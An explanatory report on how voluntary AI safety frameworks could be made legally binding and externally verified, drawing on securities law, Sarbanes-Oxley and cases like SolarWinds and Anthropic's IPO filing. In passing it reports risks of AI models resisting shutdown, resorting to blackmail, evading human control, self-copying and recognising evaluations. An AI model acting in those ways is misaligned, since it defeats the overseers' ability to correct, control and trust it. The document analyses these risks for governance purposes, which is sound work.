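# Making AI Safety Frameworks Binding and Externally Verified

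## What safety frameworks promise, and how financial reporting became enforceable

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it or that act against the people running them. The companies that publish frameworks are mostly frontier developers, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. They began doing so voluntarily, and for the most part they still decide for themselves what a framework contains, whether they have followed it and when to change it.

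Financial reporting was once in a similar position. Before 1933, no federal law required American companies that sold shares to the public to publish accounts for investors. Over the next seventy years, Congress built a system in which executives certify the accounts, outside auditors check them, a separate board inspects the auditors, and false statements can lead to damages or prison. People disagree about whether the same legal tools would work for safety frameworks, and the disagreement centers on the details of both systems.

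### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, was the first to put it into practice, with a Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 19 September that year. It modelled the scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with a set of precautions. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, counted as ASL-2 because it could give some information relevant to weapons, but little beyond what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths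 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dividing lines between levels are the capability thresholds, and the rest of the policy depends on them.

A company runs tests, usually called evaluations, to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic committed to running them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It intended the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one check could then increase fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of about 1.5 below the dangerous level.

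The safeguards came in two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. At ASL-3, they had to make theft by criminals unlikely and theft by states expensive. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model. At ASL-3, they included a trial in which world-class experts had to fail to extract dangerous help after dozens of hours of trying on each topic.

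Safety frameworks also need someone to make decisions. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report to the board every quarter, including on any deficiencies. The board had to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

Put together, these parts yield rules of an if-then form. The central one in the 2023 policy, restated, runs like this:

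> If a test shows warning signs of the next safety level and the security measures for that level are not yet in place, Anthropic pauses training and analyses the risk. If the analysis confirms that the model is close to the next level, Anthropic does not resume training until it has defined that level and put its security measures in place.

The policy made an exception if the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. Anthropic would then write new tests, update the policy and carry on. The company itself would judge whether the exception applied.

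The approach spread within months. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies by the UK government's count, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to specify the thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

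By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment and how they would update the document. Nine set capability thresholds, but only eight stated conditions under which they would halt development of a model.

The leading developers have kept the basic design but vary its details. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical must have safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Critical threshold came into use in September 2026. In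 *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels, and is the company's fourth version in under two years. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, voluntary. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and how it affects development and release.

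*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks of late 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that had copied the best practice of every competitor would have reached 54 percent. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they measure what companies wrote and the benchmark draws on earlier work by one of the same researchers. It is harder to dismiss the finding that most companies qualified their most significant steps, including pausing, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such wording makes it hard to establish afterwards whether a company kept its promise.

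### What became of one promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its safety levels one step ahead of its models, rather than all at once. Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define ASL-4 and the tests for its warning signs. The pause rule depended on this, since a company cannot tell that a model is approaching a safety level it has not defined.

In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL referred to sets of safeguards rather than to models. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the promise. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. Anthropic committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution,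 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with the 2023 wording that same day, and asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its website carried past versions and described the major changes. It also denied that it could update the policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change and the board had to approve it. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete reported this but noted that the detailed tests for warning signs, the other half of the original promise, were still missing.

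"Quietly" seems unfair, because the policy's own change log gave a reason for the change about seven weeks before the release. (Obsolete later amended its article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy on its site.) It is more awkward that Anthropic could drop the promise without breaking any rule. The 2023 policy allowed amendments, and Anthropic made this one before releasing its first model under ASL-3 protections.

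### Three gaps in a voluntary promise

So the company can rewrite the promise, and often it should. The Seoul signatories expected their approaches to evolve with the science and agreed to give public reasons when they did. But the pressure to revise is greatest just when a rule begins to constrain the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was reworking its framework as Astra neared the Critical threshold, two weeks before the company announced that the model had met it. Such a rewrite can tighten or loosen the rules, and an outsider has to compare the texts to find out which. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without clear justification, and argue that without change logs an observer cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating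 from them. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 set out one exception in advance. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

Nobody outside the company has a right under the framework to check it, either. Obsolete could catch the lapsed promise because both versions were public, but a skipped test or a half-finished security control doesn't show up in public documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including governments, customers and the company's own directors and senior managers. Companies decide whether to invite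 outside reviewers. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have both committed to commissioning outside reviews, but Anthropic's roughly yearly review covers only whether it followed its main procedures, not substantive outcomes. Internal checks are not much stronger. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit, the in-house team that tests whether procedures work and reports to the board.

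Companies also face no specified consequence for breaching a framework. Obsolete pointed out that in the Anthropic case, the only penalty was possible damage to the company's reputation. Signatories likewise agreed to no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline. Of the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025, twelve had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and lists IBM and Samsung separately for documents of a different kind.

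Anthropic has argued that its policy is binding inside the company. In remarks for the UK's AI safety summit, it described the policy as a formal board directive with an officer responsible for compliance, and said safety teams were hiring fast because a missed deadline could delay training and product launches. The policy does constrain staff, but it constrains the board less because the board can amend its own directive, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

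Legislators in California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to safety frameworks, and the companies have responded in part by writing a second document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with the new rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, and that framework includes internal practices that go beyond the rules. Anthropic also addresses California's statute in separate compliance documents. The companies' larger ambitions may therefore end up in a different document from the one with legal force.

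### Binding, verified, followed, good enough

A commitment is binding when the company cannot drop it at will and someone can impose a legal consequence for breaching it. It is externally verified when someone outside the company, with access to non-public evidence, has checked whether the company's claim about it is true. Either can exist without the other. Anthropic commissions a yearly external review, though no law requires it to. A statutory duty that no inspector ever checked would be binding but unverified.

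Checks also differ in what they examine. A compliance audit examines whether the company did what its own framework or the law requires, while an adequacy assessment examines whether the framework, if fully followed, would keep risk acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, though they use the term "reviews" because an audit usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. The UK and Republic of Korea governments also listed the two separately in the Seoul text. Suppose a framework requires one week of testing for whether a model can help with weapons, but dangerous abilities typically take a month to find. A company that tests for a week has complied with the framework, but the framework is inadequate.

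The distinction becomes a problem when companies write their own rules, because a developer can improve its result in a compliance audit by promising less as well as by following its framework more closely.

### How financial reporting became enforceable

Congress built most of the American system of financial reporting in two rounds of legislation, each after a collapse. The first followed the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register shares before offering them to the public. The registration must describe the company's business, finances and risks, and include accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and requires listed companies to keep reporting for as long as their shares are publicly traded. The SEC polices whether companies tell investors the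 truth about material facts, but neither law lets it decide whether a company is a good investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

These laws governed the published numbers, and for decades they largely let companies decide how to produce them. A 1977 statute did require listed companies to keep internal accounting controls. But Enron and WorldCom, which went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, both published false accounts that the same audit firm had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most of which concerns the process that produces the numbers.

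An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch misstatements in a company's accounts. For example, a software company might overstate its revenue for the year by recording a sale in December that the customer will only sign in January. A control against this could be a rule that no one may record a sale until a second person has seen the signed contract. Under section 404, management must assess every year whether such controls work and publish its conclusion. It may not call the controls effective if it finds a material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go uncaught. At larger companies, the outside auditor then gives its own opinion on the controls as well as on the accounts.

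Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the controls and have evaluated them. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any serious flaw in the controls and any fraud by managers or staff who work on the controls. Signing makes it hard for a chief executive to claim later that the finance department never mentioned the January contracts.

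Section 301 makes the audit committee, rather than the executives, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The committee's members must be directors independent of management, and it must give employees a way to raise accounting complaints anonymously. Other provisions bar the auditor from selling most kinds of consulting to a company it audits and require the lead partner to leave the account after five years. The company still pays for its own audit, and people disagree about how well the arrangement has worked.

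Before 2002, the accounting profession set its own auditing standards, and firms reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave both jobs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of listed companies and disciplines firms that don't meet them. It inspects audit files every year at firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years at the rest.

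Legal liability backs every layer. Investors who bought shares under a materially false registration statement can sue the company without proving intent. They can also sue its directors, underwriters and auditors, who can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care. For other false statements, investors and the SEC can bring fraud claims if the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing it is false faces up to twenty years in prison.

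The layers depend on one another. A prosecutor needs a named person who signed, that person needs a control report to rely on, and the report means more if an auditor has tested it. Transposed to safety frameworks, the parts might look like this:

| Part of financial reporting | Possible counterpart for a safety framework |
|---|---|
| Registration and regular reports (1933 and 1934 Acts) | A duty to publish the framework, every change to it, and regular reports on tests and safeguards |
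| Officer certification (section 302) | The chief executive signs that the company followed the framework and that its risk report leaves out nothing important |
| Control report (section 404) | A yearly public assessment of whether required steps, such as a sign-off before release, work in practice |
| Audit committee (section 301) | Independent directors who hire the outside reviewer and receive anonymous complaints from staff |
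| Outside auditor | A reviewer with access to models, logs and employees |
| PCAOB | A body that sets standards for reviewers and inspects their work |
| Liability | Penalties and lawsuits for false safety claims, and perhaps for breach of the framework itself |

The table does not show who writes the standards. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting standards that a separate board writes, so the company cannot pass by weakening them. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, which is both its promise and the standard it is measured against.

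People who want frameworks to be more binding disagree about which of these parts to borrow. Some argue that securities law already covers safety promises, because a developer that misleads investors about safety is liable like any other company that misleads them. Others would rely on corporate law, specifically directors' duty to oversee central risks and the public missions in some developers' charters. Supporters of transparency statutes would require developers to publish a framework and tell the truth about it, but let them decide most of its contents. Another group wants the requirements of Sarbanes-Oxley itself, including internal controls and a mandatory outside audit. People who doubt that company-written standards can ever be enough prefer licensed verifiers, an industry regulator, or direct government approval of models. Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that companies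 promise more when nobody can punish them for falling short, so enforcement would weaken their promises.

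## The view that securities law already polices safety promises

A company that sells shares to Americans may not lie about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, including how it handles danger. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine often jokes that everything is securities fraud, because when a listed company does something bad and its share price falls, shareholders sue over not having been told. On this view, a safety framework doesn't need its own statute. A frontier developer that announces it tests every model for the ability to help someone make biological weapons has made a factual claim, and if the claim is false, the developer is liable just as it would be for inventing revenue.

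This view has some merit. Securities law covers statements in any medium, so it applies to a policy on a website as well as an annual report. Investors can sue without waiting for a regulator. The SEC can subpoena documents and staff, and when its sanctions in a case exceed $1 million, it pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects. Nobody has to define an adequate safeguard, because a court only compares the company's statements with the facts.

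Safety claims also matter commercially to the companies that make them. Anthropic stresses safety to attract business customers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It has also warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. A company that has given investors this warning in writing will struggle to argue later that they didn't care about its safety claims.

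### Two ways to sue over a false statement

Most securities-fraud suits rest on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the 1934 Act. It forbids false statements of material fact, and it forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. An investor who sues must prove six things:

1. The company made a materially false or misleading statement.
2. It acted with scienter, meaning that it knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it.
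3. The statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of shares.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The falsehood, and not some other event, caused the loss.

Thousands of shareholders could hardly prove reliance one at a time, so class actions depend on a presumption that the Supreme Court let judges make in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Because the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly.

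In 1995, Congress made securities fraud suits harder to bring. An investor must now start with specific facts that support a strong inference that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and generally gets no documents from the company while the judge decides whether those facts are enough. This is a serious obstacle to enforcing a safety framework, because the evidence of a skipped test is usually in internal documents. A suit will tend to need a leak, a whistleblower or a government inquiry first.

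Section 11 of the 1933 Act is much easier on investors, but it applies only to the registration statement.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Public statements in any medium | The registration statement, judged as of the day it took effect |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold shares while the falsehood distorted the price | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
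| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing reasonable care |
| Silence | Unlawful only if it makes another statement misleading | Also unlawful if SEC rules required the company to disclose the fact |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company can reduce damages by proving another cause |
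| Safe harbor for forward-looking statements | Available in private suits | Not available for an initial public offering |

The safe harbor in the last row also dates from 1995. It protects predictions, plans and goals if the company identifies them as such and attaches meaningful warnings about what could prove them wrong. It also protects them if the investor can't show that the speaker actually knew they were false. Much of a safety framework consists of plans, such as "we will not deploy a model without this safeguard," which is largely about the future. The safe harbor doesn't protect statements about the past, such as "we tested this model for four weeks."

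Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor, which also doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC. Courts still give some weight to specific warnings in a prospectus under an older, judge-made doctrine.

### Which safety statements count

Courts decide whether an event that may never happen is material by considering both its probability and the size of its effect. A small chance of an accident that would ruin the company can therefore be material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who study AI risk already reason this way.

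Judges dismiss legal claims based on praise too vague for anyone to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. The standard example is "We are committed to safety." A statement like "A second team approves every release" is not puffery, because it is either true or false. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "as appropriate" around the most significant steps in most frameworks, and these phrases make a commitment harder to use in court and harder to check.

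Many safety claims are opinions, such as a developer's statement that it believes a model falls below its threshold for biological risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a company's stated belief that its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a developer could mislead investors by stating a belief about biological risk without having tested the model properly. One dissenting researcher probably wouldn't make the opinion misleading, since the Court said investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence.

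The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Investors complained that Macquarie hadn't mentioned a coming shipping rule that would cut demand for the high-sulphur fuel oil its subsidiary stored. The justices held unanimously that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required disclosure. So a listed developer that publishes nothing about a failed safety test is usually safe under Rule 10b-5. If it publishes four tests that its model passed and omits a fifth that the model failed, it may have told a half-truth. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend publishing less.

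Risk warnings can mislead too. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue, because the company had presented misuse that had already happened as a hypothetical risk. Some other courts have been less receptive to this argument. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. An AI developer risks a similar lawsuit if it warns that its models "could" evade human control when one of them has already done so in a serious incident.

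### Massey, Boeing and SolarWinds

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and that its injury rate was better than the industry's. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company had understated the rate and hidden serious violations. In 2012 a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million. Prosecutors charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, partly over an assurance after the explosion that the company did not condone violations and strove to comply with the rules. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards, a misdemeanor, but acquitted him of misleading investors and the SEC.

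A month after a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing gave this assurance, which sounds like puffery, after an internal review had identified a safety issue in the flight-control software and while the company was already working on a fix. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle charges of misleading investors, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC alleged only negligence, which is enough under another provision that private investors can't use. The same year, a federal judge in Chicago let part of the investors' own suit go forward.

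*SEC v. SolarWinds* is the securities case most like one about a safety framework, because it concerned a policy that the company had published on its website. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which went to some 18,000 customers, and the breach became public in 2020. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in 2023.

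SolarWinds' website carried a Security Statement with specific claims, including that the company enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they didn't need, and quoted an internal presentation that described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that the fraud claim over this statement could proceed, finding that the SEC had plausibly alleged "flat falsehoods" about access controls. It didn't matter that SolarWinds had written the statement mainly for customers, since investors could read it too. The same argument could apply to a safety framework.

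Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's other claims. He ruled that the general boasts about security in SolarWinds' press releases and blog posts were puffery. He also found the risk warnings in its SEC filings stark enough to alert investors, and held that the company did not have to revise them after two earlier incidents whose connection it hadn't yet understood.

The SEC had also argued that poor cybersecurity breached the 1977 law on "internal accounting controls". That law requires controls that allow access to company assets only with management's permission, and the SEC counted source code and databases as assets. Engelmayer held that the phrase refers to financial accounting controls, which keep a company's books accurate. On this reading, the law doesn't cover controls that guard a model's weights or delay a release until safety tests are done.

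No appeals court considered these rulings. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case and agreed not to refile it. Private investors had already obtained a $26 million settlement in a separate suit over the same Security Statement. Developers face much more risk from specific claims about their practices than from general statements that they care about safety.

### One broken promise, element by element

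Suppose a publicly traded AI developer writes in its annual report in February that it never releases a model above its biological-risk threshold without a filter that screens every conversation for weapons-related requests. In June it releases such a model to some business customers with the filter switched off, because the filter slows the model down. Its August quarterly report repeats the February sentence. In October a newspaper reports that the filter was off for those customers, and the share price falls from $100 to $88.

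The August statement was false, but the February statement was true when the company made it. Breaking a promise later doesn't make it a lie unless the company already meant to break it. People who bought shares before August therefore have a weak claim, since courts disagree about when a company must correct a statement that has since become false. The safe harbor doesn't cover present facts, and "never releases" describes what the company does now, even if the company argues that the sentence is also a policy for the future.

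Materiality seems easy to prove if the developer sells itself on safety, and the fall in the share price helps. Scienter is harder to prove because the engineer knew the filter was off, but the executives who approved the August report may not have, and courts differ on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the framework requires a named officer to sign off on every release, the sign-off form could settle that question, so following the framework closely produces the evidence an investor would need.

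The statement is plainly connected with share trading because it appeared in a report to investors. Courts can presume that investors relied on it, but the company can rebut that presumption by showing that the statement never affected the share price. Goldman Sachs did this in 2023, when an appeals court decertified a class of investors because the bank's assurances about conflicts of interest were too generic. A statement that names a safeguard and gives an exact threshold is much less generic than those assurances.

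The last step is to calculate the loss. Suppose $4 of the $12 fall came from a bad day for all technology shares. Investors who bought at $100 between August and October then lost $8 a share because of the falsehood, or $400 million if they still hold 50 million shares. But the 1995 law also caps damages at the purchase price minus the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the price rebounds and averages $97 over that period, investors can recover at most $3 a share, or $150 million.

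If the sentence had appeared in a registration statement that took effect in August, the company would be liable under Section 11 even if every executive had honestly believed it. If the registration statement had taken effect in February, there would be no Section 11 claim, because the sentence was still true then.

Securities law punishes a company for misdescribing its safeguards, but it doesn't require the company to keep them. The developer could have avoided all this by editing its framework in May to allow exceptions for trusted customers, then describing the new rule accurately in August. Anthropic did much the same with the early promise whose disappearance Obsolete reported.

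### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and went public the next month, so Section 11 now applies to its safety claims. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its legal form as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A judge would probably call that puffery. The cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff review and question filings, but they don't inspect a developer's models to check its safety claims.

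Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI could progress beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports warnings that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that flaws could pass from one model to its successors in ways that are hard to detect. The damage from a catastrophe might also exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

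The warnings also cover safety testing. Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will spot every capability it should restrict. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on a September draft in which Anthropic called models' possible awareness of its evaluations "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, and said some capabilities might come to light only after release, through a serious incident. In the draft, Anthropic also described the returns on safety spending as unclear and gave no figure for that spending.

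Warnings this frank are good legal protection, because an investor who loses money after a catastrophe will find it hard to claim that Anthropic hid the possibility. Anthropic also disclosed some past events instead of describing every risk as hypothetical, which is the kind of disclosure Facebook's investors said was missing. For example, it told investors that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that a few of the attempts had succeeded.

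Zvi Mowshowitz, however, argues in a close reading on the blog thezvi that the document isn't frank, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Wang and Soni likewise quote the draft, which describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. If Mowshowitz is right, securities law has little to add, since investors can't sue over a promise to slow down that the company never made.

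The filing contains claims that could turn out to be false. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic states that before each release its Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. If the team had skipped a model before the filing took effect, and the omission was material, investors would have a Section 11 claim without needing to prove intent. But Anthropic commits itself to very little about developing or releasing models, because it says it makes those decisions case by case.

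The separate Responsible Scaling Policy is more exact in one place, requiring both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. Investors could sue over a false public claim that this approval was given, but they would have a much harder time suing over the approval of a poor argument.

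### A proposal for AI disclosure through the SEC

Strauss and colleagues think existing law is the right starting point but that companies disclose too little under it. They collected 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 on Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events within four business days. A language model rated about two-thirds of the filings it could classify as positive. Most filings were about business matters such as contracts, and few mentioned safety or guardrails. The large technology companies made very few of the filings, partly because an event that would transform a small company may be immaterial to Amazon. This difference in what counts as material is also a problem for the proposal.

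The plan has five parts and borrows from the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity:

- The SEC would issue guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material, including major outages, systemic model failures and significant changes to safety guardrails.
- Form 8-K would get a dedicated item for material AI incidents.
- Annual reports would explain who oversees AI, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which outside suppliers it depends on.
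- The SEC would keep prosecuting misleading claims about AI.
- Congress would make it harder for very large companies to stay private.

Guidance on guardrails and a yearly account of testing would help with safety frameworks. Investors would have more specific statements to compare with a company's conduct, and the company would find it harder to weaken a safeguard without telling anyone.

But Strauss and colleagues deliberately base the system on business impact instead of technical capability. A company would have to report a model that mispriced loans if the losses were large enough, but it might not have to report one that came close to giving a novice a workable recipe for a weapon if it caught the problem in testing and no customer noticed. Safety frameworks exist largely to deal with the second kind of event. Unless the SEC interpreted materiality broadly, the proposal would reveal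 more about failures that have already cost money than about near misses.

### Who can sue, and for what

Securities law compensates people who traded shares at the wrong price. A person injured by an attacker who had a model's help has no claim under it, and would need to use other law, such as product liability, consumer protection or public nuisance. Rule 10b-5 covers only people who bought or sold shares, so even a shareholder who held on throughout can't sue under it. Damages also depend on the change in share price rather than on the harm the model does. In the example above, investors could recover $150 million whether the unfiltered model hurt nobody or helped to kill a thousand people, provided the share price moved in the same way.

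A company's share price might not fall when investors learn that it skipped a promised safety test. They may like the news if the test was slow and skipping it helped the company beat a competitor to market. Investors who lost nothing have no private claim under Rule 10b-5, though the SEC can still sue because it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. A buyer whose shares still trade above the offering price also recovers nothing under Section 11, however false the registration statement, because the section measures damages from the price paid, capped at the offering price.

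Section 11 claims may also become hard to bring soon after trading begins. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to let directors, officers and certain employees sell some of their shares from the first day of trading. If shares from outside the offering mix with registered ones on the exchange, later buyers may be unable to show which kind they own.

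Private companies are even less exposed. Rule 10b-5 applies when they sell shares, but they publish no quarterly reports, and Section 11 doesn't apply unless they register an offering. Without a public market, each investor usually has to prove that they relied on the misleading statement. Companies can also stay private for longer than before. Strauss and colleagues explain that since 2012 a company has generally had to register only when it has 2,000 shareholders of record, up from 500, or 500 who don't meet the wealth or income test for an accredited investor. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder, and employees paid in stock don't count at all. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind those vehicles and cap private fundraising at, for example, $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Anthropic's listing has closed this gap for one major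 developer, but safety across the industry shouldn't depend on whether each company chooses to go public.

Listed companies now have a way to reduce their exposure too, by requiring investors to arbitrate securities claims. For years the SEC had an unwritten policy of refusing to speed up approval of a share offering if the company's governing documents included such a requirement, which in practice kept these companies from going public. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect its decision. Mondaq's *IPO Claims Moving From Courtroom To Conference Room* explains that the SEC took no position on whether the clauses were a good idea.

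SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, became the first major company to use the new policy when it went public in 2026. Its bylaws name the Texas Business Court as the main forum. That court can't hear Rule 10b-5 cases, because federal law reserves claims under the 1934 Act for federal courts, and the bylaws send those cases to arbitration. Section 11 claims stay in the Texas court. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* describes this division as intentional.

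The ban on class actions may matter more than the choice of forum. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026), the ban appears to apply in every forum, and shareholders also give up jury trials. Without a class action, an investor who has lost $800 will not hire experts to reconstruct what a safety team knew and when. Officials in New York and California objected to SpaceX's terms, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that arbitration also removes review by an appeals court. Without appeals, judges would have fewer chances to develop the doctrines that safety cases depend on.

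These clauses may not survive. The federal securities acts forbid investors to waive the acts' protections, and Simpson Thacher (2025) advised companies to expect further litigation over that prohibition and over state law. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and a 2025 amendment to Delaware law requires companies that restrict where shareholders bring certain claims to allow those claims in at least one Delaware court. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that the amendment doesn't cover arbitration, and that federal law would override it if it did.

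Legal 500's review of Anthropic's seven draft filings mentions no arbitration clause among the notable terms, which is weak evidence that the company hasn't adopted one. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust only if they have held at least 10 percent of a defined pool of votes for a year. That limit doesn't affect ordinary securities claims.

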